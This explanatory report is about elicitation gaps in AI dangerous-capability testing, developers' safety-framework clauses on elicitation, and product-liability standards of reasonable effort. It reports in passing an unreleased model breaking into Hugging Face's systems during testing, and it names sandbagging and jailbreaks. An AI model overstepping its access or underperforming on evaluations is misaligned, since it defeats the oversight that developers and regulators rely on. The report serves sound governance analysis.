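# Judging whether an outside demonstration shows that an AI developer tested its model too weakly

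## What elicitation is and why outsiders can find more than the developer reported

In AI testing, elicitation is the technical work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The same model may fail when given a plain request and succeed when an engineer rewrites the request, gives the model a command line or lets it work ten times as long. Developers of the most capable models do this work before release to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. Outsiders do it too, and after release they sometimes get more out of a model than its developer reported. The difference between the two results is called an elicitation gap. It may be a sign of under-elicitation, meaning that the developer tried so little that its result understates what the relevant users or attackers could get, or it may show only that the outsiders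 tried something no sensible pre-release test would have included.

This report concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something that would help to cause severe harm. One example is ExploitGym, a set of 869 cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI ran it on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, and described the procedure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. Each challenge gives the model a program with a known flaw, the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to turn that input into a working attack on a copy of the program running elsewhere. If the attack works, the model can read a secret string, called the flag, which the test generates afresh. OpenAI counts a success only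 if the model retrieves the flag and an AI judge confirms that the attack used the intended flaw, and it gives no credit for partial progress. The test machine stays offline, and OpenAI limits the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but not the time.

A captured flag matters only when someone links it to a decision. Developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they commit to strengthening their safeguards. They publish the thresholds, tests and safeguards in a policy for managing severe risks, or framework for short. The research organisation METR counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the top cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems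 without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

ExploitGym cannot settle that question, since its flaws are known and the model gets a head start on each. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on a real browser and a real operating-system kernel, with experts supervising, and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first. An outside demonstration is a published result by someone other than the developer on what a released model can do. It bears directly only on the first step of this sequence, measuring what the model can do.

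### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that misses a flag may still have the skill to capture it. It may have run out of tokens one step from the end, refused because the request looked criminal, or received only half the instructions because of a bug. A captured flag does prove that the model has the skill, as long as it did not cheat.

Let *e* stand for everything the tester chooses (prompt, tools, budget, further training) and S(*e*) for the model's score under those choices. The developer tries a collection D of such set-ups and reports the maximum of S over D. An attacker picks from another collection, A. If A includes everything in D, the developer's figure can't exceed the attacker's best possible score, and the two are equal only if the developer tried a set-up as good as any in A.

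But a developer can put things into D that few attackers have, such as a safeguard-free version of the model, also called helpful-only, which rarely or never refuses. With that version, a developer may record a score higher than any real misuser could reach. A sound score is always a lower bound on what the best elicitation anyone ever finds will produce. The reference attacker is the misuser whose skill, money and time the developer means its evaluation to match. Whether the score is also a lower bound on what this attacker could achieve depends on how hard the developer tried, and most disputes about elicitation gaps are about this question.

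OpenAI's system card describes its evaluations as a lower bound and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding could bring out more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about computing power in *More compute, more capability*. It treats capability as a curve that rises with the number of tokens the model may use, so a test that stops while the curve is still rising has not found the top. No model finished one of AISI's simulated network attacks until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim without an account of the elicitation as a "claim about a testing configuration".

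Scores can also be too high, in which case they are not a lower bound on what the model can do. On a related benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different historical flaw in the same software and broke in through that one. OpenAI warns that such memories may have inflated Astra's perfect score there. Refusals can make scores too low. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as a success. OpenAI calls scores adjusted this way a conservative upper bound. That is right for refusals, but better elicitation could also raise the score on questions the model tried and got wrong.

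### What outsiders can add

AISI, which describes elicitation as part science and part craft, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: better prompts, outside tools, many candidate answers with a choice of the best, and several copies of a model criticising one another. Counting everything that someone outside the company might bring to a missed flag, there are five kinds of addition:

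- Outsiders can build a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry, or supply tools that the developer withheld, such as the internet access that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym shuts off.
- They can raise the inference budget, which is the tokens, attempts, running time and money a model may spend on a task, by letting it run past the developer's cap or by trying one challenge a hundred times.
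- They can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on attack-writing or on not refusing, wherever the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or offers fine-tuning as a service, and elsewhere they can look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals.
- They can contribute expert labour, with a security researcher pointing the model at promising code and calling it back from dead ends, which OpenAI forbade its own experts to do in the browser and kernel trials because it wanted to measure the model working alone.
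- They can use techniques that nobody had invented on release day, and *The Elicitation Game* refers to numerous cases in which capabilities came to light this way, some of them long after a model's release.

A real demonstration usually mixes several of these, and sometimes the additions contribute more to the result than the model does. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine flaws in a small program and had a very small language model look for them. Inside a pipeline of pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and crash detection, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none, though it did point to two of the faulty lines. The team had tuned the pipeline on those same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would find others. The difference between the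 two runs is more useful because it shows how much the result depended on the hand-made parts. Riegler and colleagues conclude that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. Anyone who cites an outside result against a developer needs to know how much of it the model contributed.

### What a gap proves by itself

An outside team beating the developer's score is, by itself, very little evidence that the developer tested too weakly. A company tests with a limited staff for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry's own association, lists resource constraints among the reasons developers choose one kind of assessment over another, since tests with human experts take far more time than automated ones. After release, there is no limit on the number of testers or their time. Suppose 200 outside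 teams work on a model independently and each has only a 2% chance of beating the developer's score. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The successful team publishes, and most of the others do not. Riegler and colleagues accept that somebody with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model can exceed the developer's figure, even if the developer reported it honestly. They still think the developer should publish its result as a lower bound together with the test conditions, monitor use where it can, and do its elicitation before release where it will have no control afterwards.

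A critic can argue that the developer has advantages the 200 teams lack. The developer has the model's weights, can remove its refusals, can train it on the task in question and can look up what its training data contained. Its staff have also spent months learning how to make the model perform well. The developer can share these advantages with outside specialists, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, a helpful-only version of Astra before release. If someone with an ordinary account and a few free evenings then beats the reported score, the developer could have done the same more easily. The critic can add that if calling a score a "lower bound" excused every gap, a promise of thorough testing would not commit a developer to anything.

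The critic is right that some gaps are damning, but the arithmetic still means that careful and careless developers alike should expect someone to publish a gap eventually. The existence of a gap therefore does little to distinguish them. The absence of a gap doesn't show that a developer tested carefully either, since it may mean only that nobody looked, or that the developer's terms of access kept people from looking properly.

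How much an outside demonstration counts against a developer depends on what the outsiders added and whether the reference attacker could have added it too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a similar test for developers' safety policies, grading whether a developer's elicitation is comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors. A stronger result than the one reported counts heavily against the developer if a lone criminal could have got it with a public scaffold and a small budget, but much less if it took a team of specialists and a technique from the year after the developer's tests.

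### Four findings that a gap may support

The argument from "outsiders got more out of the model" to "the company was reckless" involves four separate findings. They are easy to skip over, but each needs its own evidence.

The mildest conclusion is that the developer's reported score was too low, which does not imply that anyone was at fault. An outside demonstration is enough to establish this if the outsiders used the same model on a comparable task and their success was genuine.

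Whether testing was careless depends on what a competent tester would have done with the knowledge available at the time. That standard can change, as it has for token caps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that a larger token budget had until recently made little difference, because many models soon got stuck. For models from about November 2025 onwards, it made a large difference on cybersecurity tasks. A modest cap was therefore a sensible way to save compute in early 2025. A developer that applied the same cap to a cybersecurity test in late 2026, without checking whether scores were still rising, would need a good explanation.

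Whether the developer broke a written promise depends on the promise's wording. METR found commitments on capability elicitation in seven of the twelve policies it compared, so a developer with one of the other five could test badly without breaking any clause about how hard it must try to elicit its model's capabilities. A company that has promised to find the limit of what its model can do, however, may break that promise even with testing that most engineers would call thorough.

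The most serious finding is that the safety decision was wrong, for instance that the company released a model with weaker safeguards than its real capability called for. Showing that a reported score was too low often doesn't establish this. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, a test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures, where OpenAI's warning line was 54%. If an outsider reached 60% with a better prompt, the reported score would have been far too low, but the classification would not change, because three other tests had already led OpenAI to treat the model as "High" in biology and apply the matching safeguards. Even a score that crosses a warning line doesn't show that the model would cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons,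 and finds it unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

The situation is different when a developer has relied on a low result to stay below a threshold. OpenAI decided that Astra did not reach "High" in AI self-improvement, partly because the model scored 78.05%, below the warning line, on a set of real bugs from the company's research. Better elicitation could change that classification and the safeguards OpenAI must apply. Outsiders would first have to build a comparable test, since the bugs come from OpenAI's internal experiments.

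## Finding what the developer promised about elicitation

To judge whether a developer broke its promise, a reader has to find the elicitation clause, which is the part of a framework, code or law that sets how hard the developer must try to bring out a model's capabilities. The clause is rarely longer than a few sentences. Some developers put it under its own heading, but others leave it in the middle of a section on evaluations without using the word "elicitation", so it helps to also search for "scaffolding", "refusals", "fine-tuning" and "full capability".

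An elicitation clause usually has four parts that a reader can check separately: the level of effort, the reference attacker, the version of the model that the developer will test, and the tools and further training it will give that model. The verb also matters, because "we will" is a stronger promise than "we seek to".

### Which text applied on the release date

The version of the policy in force on the day of release normally applies, because developers promise to test before they deploy. If the text changed between the tests and the release, both versions are worth reading, since a developer that weakened its elicitation clause would have to explain why.

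Anthropic makes this step easy by keeping a public list of the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with their effective dates (Anthropic, 2026). By July 2026 there were nine versions, five of them from that year. Version 2.2 was in force on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect two weeks later. Someone who beats Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 today has to judge those results against version 2.2, which is much stricter about elicitation than version 3.0.

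OpenAI's promises take more work to find. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company is doing so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and because another unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that second model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

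When a developer announces a rewrite of its framework, the old version still applies until the new one is published. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. No successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 2 applies to Astra's September release and will apply to later models until OpenAI publishes something newer.

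A developer may also have a second document, written for regulators. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The statute sets no level of elicitation but holds each developer to its own framework. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. An accusation that a company broke its word may therefore rest on a different document from an accusation that it broke the law, and the wording of the two documents can differ considerably.

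### OpenAI's list of measures

The most specific elicitation clause in force at any large developer is in section 3.1 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI describes its evaluations as "intended to approximate the full capability" that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. The methods it lists are the highest-capability settings, a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the relevant tests, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI also says that elicitation should match the access outsiders will have, and gives the example of fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

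The critic has the better case for reading this as a promise rather than only a statement of intent. OpenAI's defenders can point to the word "intended", which comes before the whole list, but the next sentence begins "These measures are taken", which plainly states what OpenAI does. If OpenAI tested a model with a scaffold well below the best available, that statement was false for that model, whatever the company intended.

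The promised level of effort is "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". That is less than the most anyone could do, and it depends on who the threat actors are. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its Critical threshold concerns experts or a model that completes the work with no human intervention. The cybersecurity thresholds describe what the model can do but don't specify an attacker. The Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to specifying one, in its middle cybersecurity tier, which covers substantial help to "small organizations".

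The wording about the attacker and the wording about the scaffold are slightly at odds, because a novice would not build the best scaffold, though one might download it. A critic who beats OpenAI's biology score with a public scaffold can rely on the wording about scaffolds without proving what novices do in practice. Because that wording says "presently-available", a scaffold counts if it was public when OpenAI ran its tests, but not if it was published a month later. It is unclear whether "available" includes a competitor's private software, but OpenAI could hardly use software it had no access to, so the sensible reading covers public scaffolds and OpenAI's own.

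An outsider can sometimes check the part about refusals without running any tests. Astra's score on the hands-on biology test rose when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and the size of the gain implies that the model declined or dodged about 16 of the 60 questions. That is 27%, which is hard to call negligible. If these were safety refusals, and OpenAI had no result from a more compliant version, then by its own figures it departed from the letter of the clause. OpenAI could answer that counting refusals as successes guards against the error the clause is meant to prevent, and that it applied the High safeguards in biology anyway. This is a good answer about safety, but OpenAI would still not have done what the clause says.

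OpenAI has promised less about fine-tuning over time. In the December 2023 beta version of the framework, the company promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2023). In version 2, fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI would do before releasing weights. If customers can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers, an outsider who gets a higher score by training it further has not shown a breach of this clause. This changes if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights. OpenAI lists both among the changes that can require a new round of testing.

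Two other sentences in the framework often come up in disputes. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that it measures "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. In section 3.1, where it describes the procedure in detail and ties it to a particular adversary, it writes that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A fair reader gives the detailed passage more weight than the introduction, which taken alone would make every higher outside score a broken promise. But the lower-bound sentence doesn't excuse every weak test, because OpenAI also commits to including this uncertainty in its assessments and to reassessing as elicitation techniques improve.

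The legal text, the Frontier Governance Framework, is much less specific. In it, OpenAI promises a risk assessment process that includes "state-of-the-art evaluations" and repeats that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound, but makes no promise about scaffolds, refusal rates or fine-tuning. OpenAI's most testable commitments are therefore in the document it has not designated as its framework under California law.

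### Google's "appropriate scaffolding"

Google's clause on elicitation is a single sentence in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026). Google writes that in its evaluations "we seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in order to also assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, given the threats Google has identified. The version 3.0 sentence, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, didn't mention inference compute or link the assessment to particular threats. Neither version of the sentence mentions refusals or fine-tuning.

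"Seek" and "appropriate" leave nearly everything to Google's judgement. A critic would have to show that Google did not try, or that no sensible person could call its scaffolding appropriate. But Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because OpenAI refers to existing scaffolds, while Google refers to "systems that will likely be produced with the model". If it was obvious in April that developers would soon connect a model to a certain kind of tool, Google can't easily justify leaving that tool out by saying that nobody had finished building it.

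Google also acknowledges that outsiders may do better. In a note on its thresholds for automated AI research, it writes that other actors may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than Google puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research itself, where it doubts that any other group would put in significantly more effort than its own staff, and so it may use its own experience of how far models speed up the work. Google has therefore told the public to expect a gap between its results and those of outsiders in biology or cybersecurity. A critic would need to ask whether Google left enough room for that gap, which depends more on the safety margin than on the elicitation clause.

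Some releases fall outside the clause. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses later versions this way only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its earlier case for safety. It may also skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. Anyone who demonstrates a surprising capability in an updated model should first find out whether Google assessed that version. If it didn't, the complaint is about Google's decision not to test rather than the quality of its scaffolding.

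### Anthropic's change from a required showing to "significant effort"

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods can go out of date as research advances.

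In the same month Anthropic published a rare admission that it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy's requirements in several ways during the first year. One was that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as letting the model answer many times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and had recorded the omissions in an internal report. The admission came from the company's own review, not an outside demonstration. A developer can therefore break an elicitation clause without anybody publishing a higher score, and the evidence may be in the company's internal files.

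Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the most demanding clause of any company policy discussed here, mainly because it put the burden of proof on Anthropic. For each model that needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

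One of the showing's four criteria was headed "Elicitation". It required Anthropic to demonstrate that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers". Anthropic had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so it had to test the model without safety training. It also promised to consider what attackers could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At minimum, it would "perform basic finetuning" for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.

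A footnote nearly defines the reference attacker. Anthropic counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic also included headroom for the chance that someone would steal the model in the following months or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products.

A small outside team that uses public tools and gets seriously useful help towards a weapon has done what Anthropic promised to show could not be done. However, version 2.2 had capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cybersecurity, where Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk, with testing before or after deployment. The elicitation criterion therefore does not apply to a hacking demonstration from that period, however impressive.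 Version 2.2 also did not require a comprehensive assessment of every model. A model needed no further testing if it was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model and less than six months of improvements in elicitation and fine-tuning had accumulated.

None of this is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. The policy's two appendices, on how Anthropic will respond to competitors and on its older system of safety levels, add nothing about elicitation. The changelog entries since the February rewrite don't mention elicitation either, so the old criterion must have disappeared in version 3.0.

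The new promise also applies to a different document, the Risk Report. It is one of Anthropic's general expectations for these reports, which cover all its deployed models and come out every three to six months. Anthropic says it will not publish one with each release, but it will publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. A critic of one release would have to argue from the Risk Report that covers the model, and that report may come out months after the release.

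Version 3.4 still has reference attackers, but they are now in the thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An outside demonstration that took three specialists and $200,000 of computing would be little evidence of what the first group could do, but the well-resourced team could easily repeat it.

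Anthropic offers outside review instead of detailed rules. Reviewers with experience of misleading evaluations may read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their criticism. Review is compulsory only when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. A capable reviewer could catch weak elicitation that a checklist would miss. Anyone without that access has only the words "significant effort" to go by, and a company the size of Anthropic could satisfy them with work that specialists would find poor. A critic alleging a breach of California law has to start from the separate compliance framework, where Anthropic has placed its legal duties.

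### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign it.

Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter sets the strictest standard of any text discussed here. Signatories must conduct evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", as reprinted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in an evaluation). Examples of these techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the computing, scaffolding and tools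 available to the model. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. They must also match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding and tools.

The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce severe risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. So a signatory can't defend weak elicitation by showing that its competitors tested in the same way, because that would show at most that it followed best practice. If researchers had published a clearly stronger method before the developer ran its tests, the developer needs a reason for not using it.

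It is hard to know which techniques were state of the art when the developer tested its model. The Code doesn't list them, and specialists disagree about which scaffold or fine-tuning method works best for a given task. Hardly anyone would expect a developer to have already adopted a method that one laboratory described in a preprint the week before, even if it may be state of the art in some sense. The minimum requirements are easier to apply. If ordinary criminals were already using a tool, or customers were already running similar models inside a certain kind of agent, a test without that tool or kind of agent would not meet the minimum.

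Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires that evaluation teams have adequate computing and time, and gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time. That is the only number in any of the elicitation texts now in force. Because it is only an example, a developer that took ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but a regulator could ask about the difference. The figure also helps in judging outside work, since an outside team that needed six months of continuous effort to beat a score went far beyond what the drafters had in mind for a normal evaluation.

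### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, G42 and xAI

The remaining clauses are shorter, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes them as they stood in December 2025.

Microsoft promises "concerted efforts" to understand a model's full capabilities, which include fine-tuning the model for the capability in question or making sure that the prompts and scaffolding bring it out. A team that did good scaffolding work but no fine-tuning has therefore kept to the text. Microsoft is unusually practical about the reference attacker. It accepts that its own budget may differ from an attacker's, and says that the resources it applies "should be extrapolated out" to those available to the actors in its threat models. A critic could therefore ask to see the extrapolation.

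Amazon uses the boldest language, saying its process includes "maximal capability evaluations" to determine the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities. Any higher outside score on such a capability shows that Amazon did not find the outer bounds. The score doesn't show that Amazon failed to run the evaluations it described, because Amazon states their purpose but doesn't guarantee success. Amazon also doesn't define a reference attacker in the clause, so it would have a harder time arguing that the outsiders used more resources than a real misuser would have.

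When Meta prepares a model for testing, it "seeks to account for" whichever existing tools and scaffolds the attacker in question could turn to. Its threat scenarios range from small cells of people with low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources, and it may consider an attacker's money and access to equipment. Meta's policy matches the assumed attacker to the threat more carefully than most policies do, though "seeks" and "may" leave Meta considerable freedom.

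G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, promises to use techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating its models. But G42 may not have to test a model in depth, because it presumes the model is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold.

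xAI had no elicitation clause. Its criteria for release concern behaviour, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider who draws a new capability out of an xAI model has not contradicted anything in that policy on how hard the company would try. But xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Code, so Appendix 3.2 may apply even though the company's own policy has no equivalent.

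### Which breaches an outsider could show

The ranking below orders clauses from easiest to hardest for an outsider to enforce. A clause is easier to enforce if its wording is specific, if the developer publishes the facts needed to check it, and if a demonstration would contradict the promise itself rather than only embarrass the company. Strict clauses do not always meet these conditions. The order is a matter of judgement, particularly in the middle.

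| Clause | What an outsider would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A better scaffold was available at the time of testing, or the tested version often refused | Proving which scaffold was "best" for the task |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A moderately resourced group could get the model to a threshold with accessible techniques | Safely demonstrating real help with a weapon |
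| EU Code, Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 | Elicitation fell below the state of the art, the relevant attackers or the expected use | Detailed reports go to the regulator and not to the public |
| Amazon | The evaluations did not try to find the outer bounds | A higher score proves failure, not lack of trying |
| G42 and Microsoft | The developer left out the promised kind of work, or in Microsoft's case the extrapolation | Most of the evidence is internal |
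| Meta | The test version ignored tools that a relevant attacker would use | "Seeks to account for" |
| Google, version 3.1 | No reasonable tester would call the scaffolding or computing appropriate | Google decides what is appropriate |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The evaluations as a whole were not state of the art | No specific measures to check |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company did not put significant effort into investigating risk | Almost any serious programme would qualify |
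| xAI | Nothing in its own policy to breach | The Code is the only text that helps |

OpenAI is at the top of this order because it wrote down measures that people can check, but the order doesn't show which company tests best. A developer that wants to avoid accusations has good reason to write something vaguer. Critics would reward that vagueness if they treated a breach of a precise clause as worse than equally weak testing under a loose one. For clauses that depend on words like "appropriate" and "significant", a critic needs a standard of reasonable effort from outside the text.

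## Setting a standard of reasonable effort with the help of product liability law

Courts have spent about a century working out how hard a manufacturer should have looked for a danger before selling its product, and their rulings can help define words like "appropriate" and "significant". Product liability law determines when a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its product. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the manufacturer behaved unreasonably. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay if the product was unsafe, even if the manufacturer was careful. Many legal systems make an exception to strict liability if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence in Europe and the state-of-the-art defence in the United States. An AI developer makes much the same argument when it says that no sensible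 tester would have tried what the outsiders tried.

### The European test of accessible knowledge

Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive (85/374/EEC), the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Article 7(e) frees the manufacturer from liability if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect.

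The United Kingdom worded this defence differently in its own law, referring to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that a British manufacturer could now escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law that way. The judges also explained that the relevant knowledge under Article 7(e) includes the most advanced knowledge of the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the particular manufacturer knew. However, that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The judges did not define "accessible" and left the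 difficult cases to national courts.

Suppose a research group posted a better elicitation method, with working code, a month before a developer ran its tests. Under this standard, the developer could not defend itself by saying that its competitors didn't use the method either, or that its own staff had missed it. But it would not be held to a method known only inside a rival's laboratory. The hard cases fall between these two, such as a trick that circulates in a private chat group of jailbreakers, or a paper that reports a large gain but leaves out the prompts. A sensible test is to call a method "accessible" if a specialist team would have found it by looking for it, since the largest developers can afford to employ such a team.

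This test is too demanding for a clause that promises only "appropriate" scaffolding. The directive determines who should bear a loss, so a manufacturer can fail the test without having done anything blameworthy. The test works better as a way to rule out accusations of careless testing, which should be dropped if even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have led a tester to the outsiders' result. A developer that fails the test may still have acted reasonably, and the American cases help to decide whether it did.

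### What changes for software on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The old directive still applies to earlier products, including GPT-6 Astra, though it is less clear how well it covers them. In the recitals to the new directive, the Council of the European Union (2024) lists AI among the reasons for the revision and acknowledges legal uncertainty about what counts as a "product". The new directive settles this by including software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

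Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence, but the manufacturer must now prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it at any time, so the model stays under its control for as long as customers use it. The "or" is open to argument, but the directive also states that courts should assess the safety of such a product as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control. The natural reading is that a developer can't rely on what was knowable on release day if a published technique later revealed the danger and the developer left the model unchanged.

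That would make the developer responsible for what it did after the technique appeared, but it would not mean the original tests were careless. Another article of the directive supports this distinction by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update came out later.

The defence may not be available in every member state. Article 18 lets states keep existing rules that make manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce such rules for specific kinds of products if the public interest justifies it.

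Many dangerous-capability evaluations concern misuse, so it matters whether a developer can avoid liability by blaming the criminal. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes involving AI agents, argues that developers with weak safety standards should not be able to use the related common-law defence that someone else's act broke the chain of causation. It would keep that defence for sophisticated jailbreaks. The same distinction is useful for elicitation. If the outsiders only reworded a request, the developer should have expected misusers to do so too. It is harder to fault the developer if the outsiders used an elaborate attack that took specialists months.

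### Why industry custom is not enough

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held two tugs liable after the last barge in each of their tows sank in a gale in March 1928. The tugs had passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather before the gale. Other tows had taken shelter after their masters received a weather forecast by radio, but the two tugs had only the crew's private radio sets, which did not work. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what prudence requires.

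Lawyers cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the rule that following industry custom is no excuse, and American courts still treat custom as evidence of reasonable care rather than a complete defence. But the facts made the case easier to decide than the rule suggests. One towing company supplied radios and the rest left the matter to their crews, so there was no settled custom against them. An adequate set was also cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand concluded that those who had thought the device necessary were right and "the others too slack".

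A developer can't justify a weak scaffold on the grounds that its competitors used equally weak ones. Its position is worse if a competitor was already using a cheap, dependable method that would have closed the gap. Failing to use an expensive method that works only occasionally would not count against it in the same way, even if one company uses that method.

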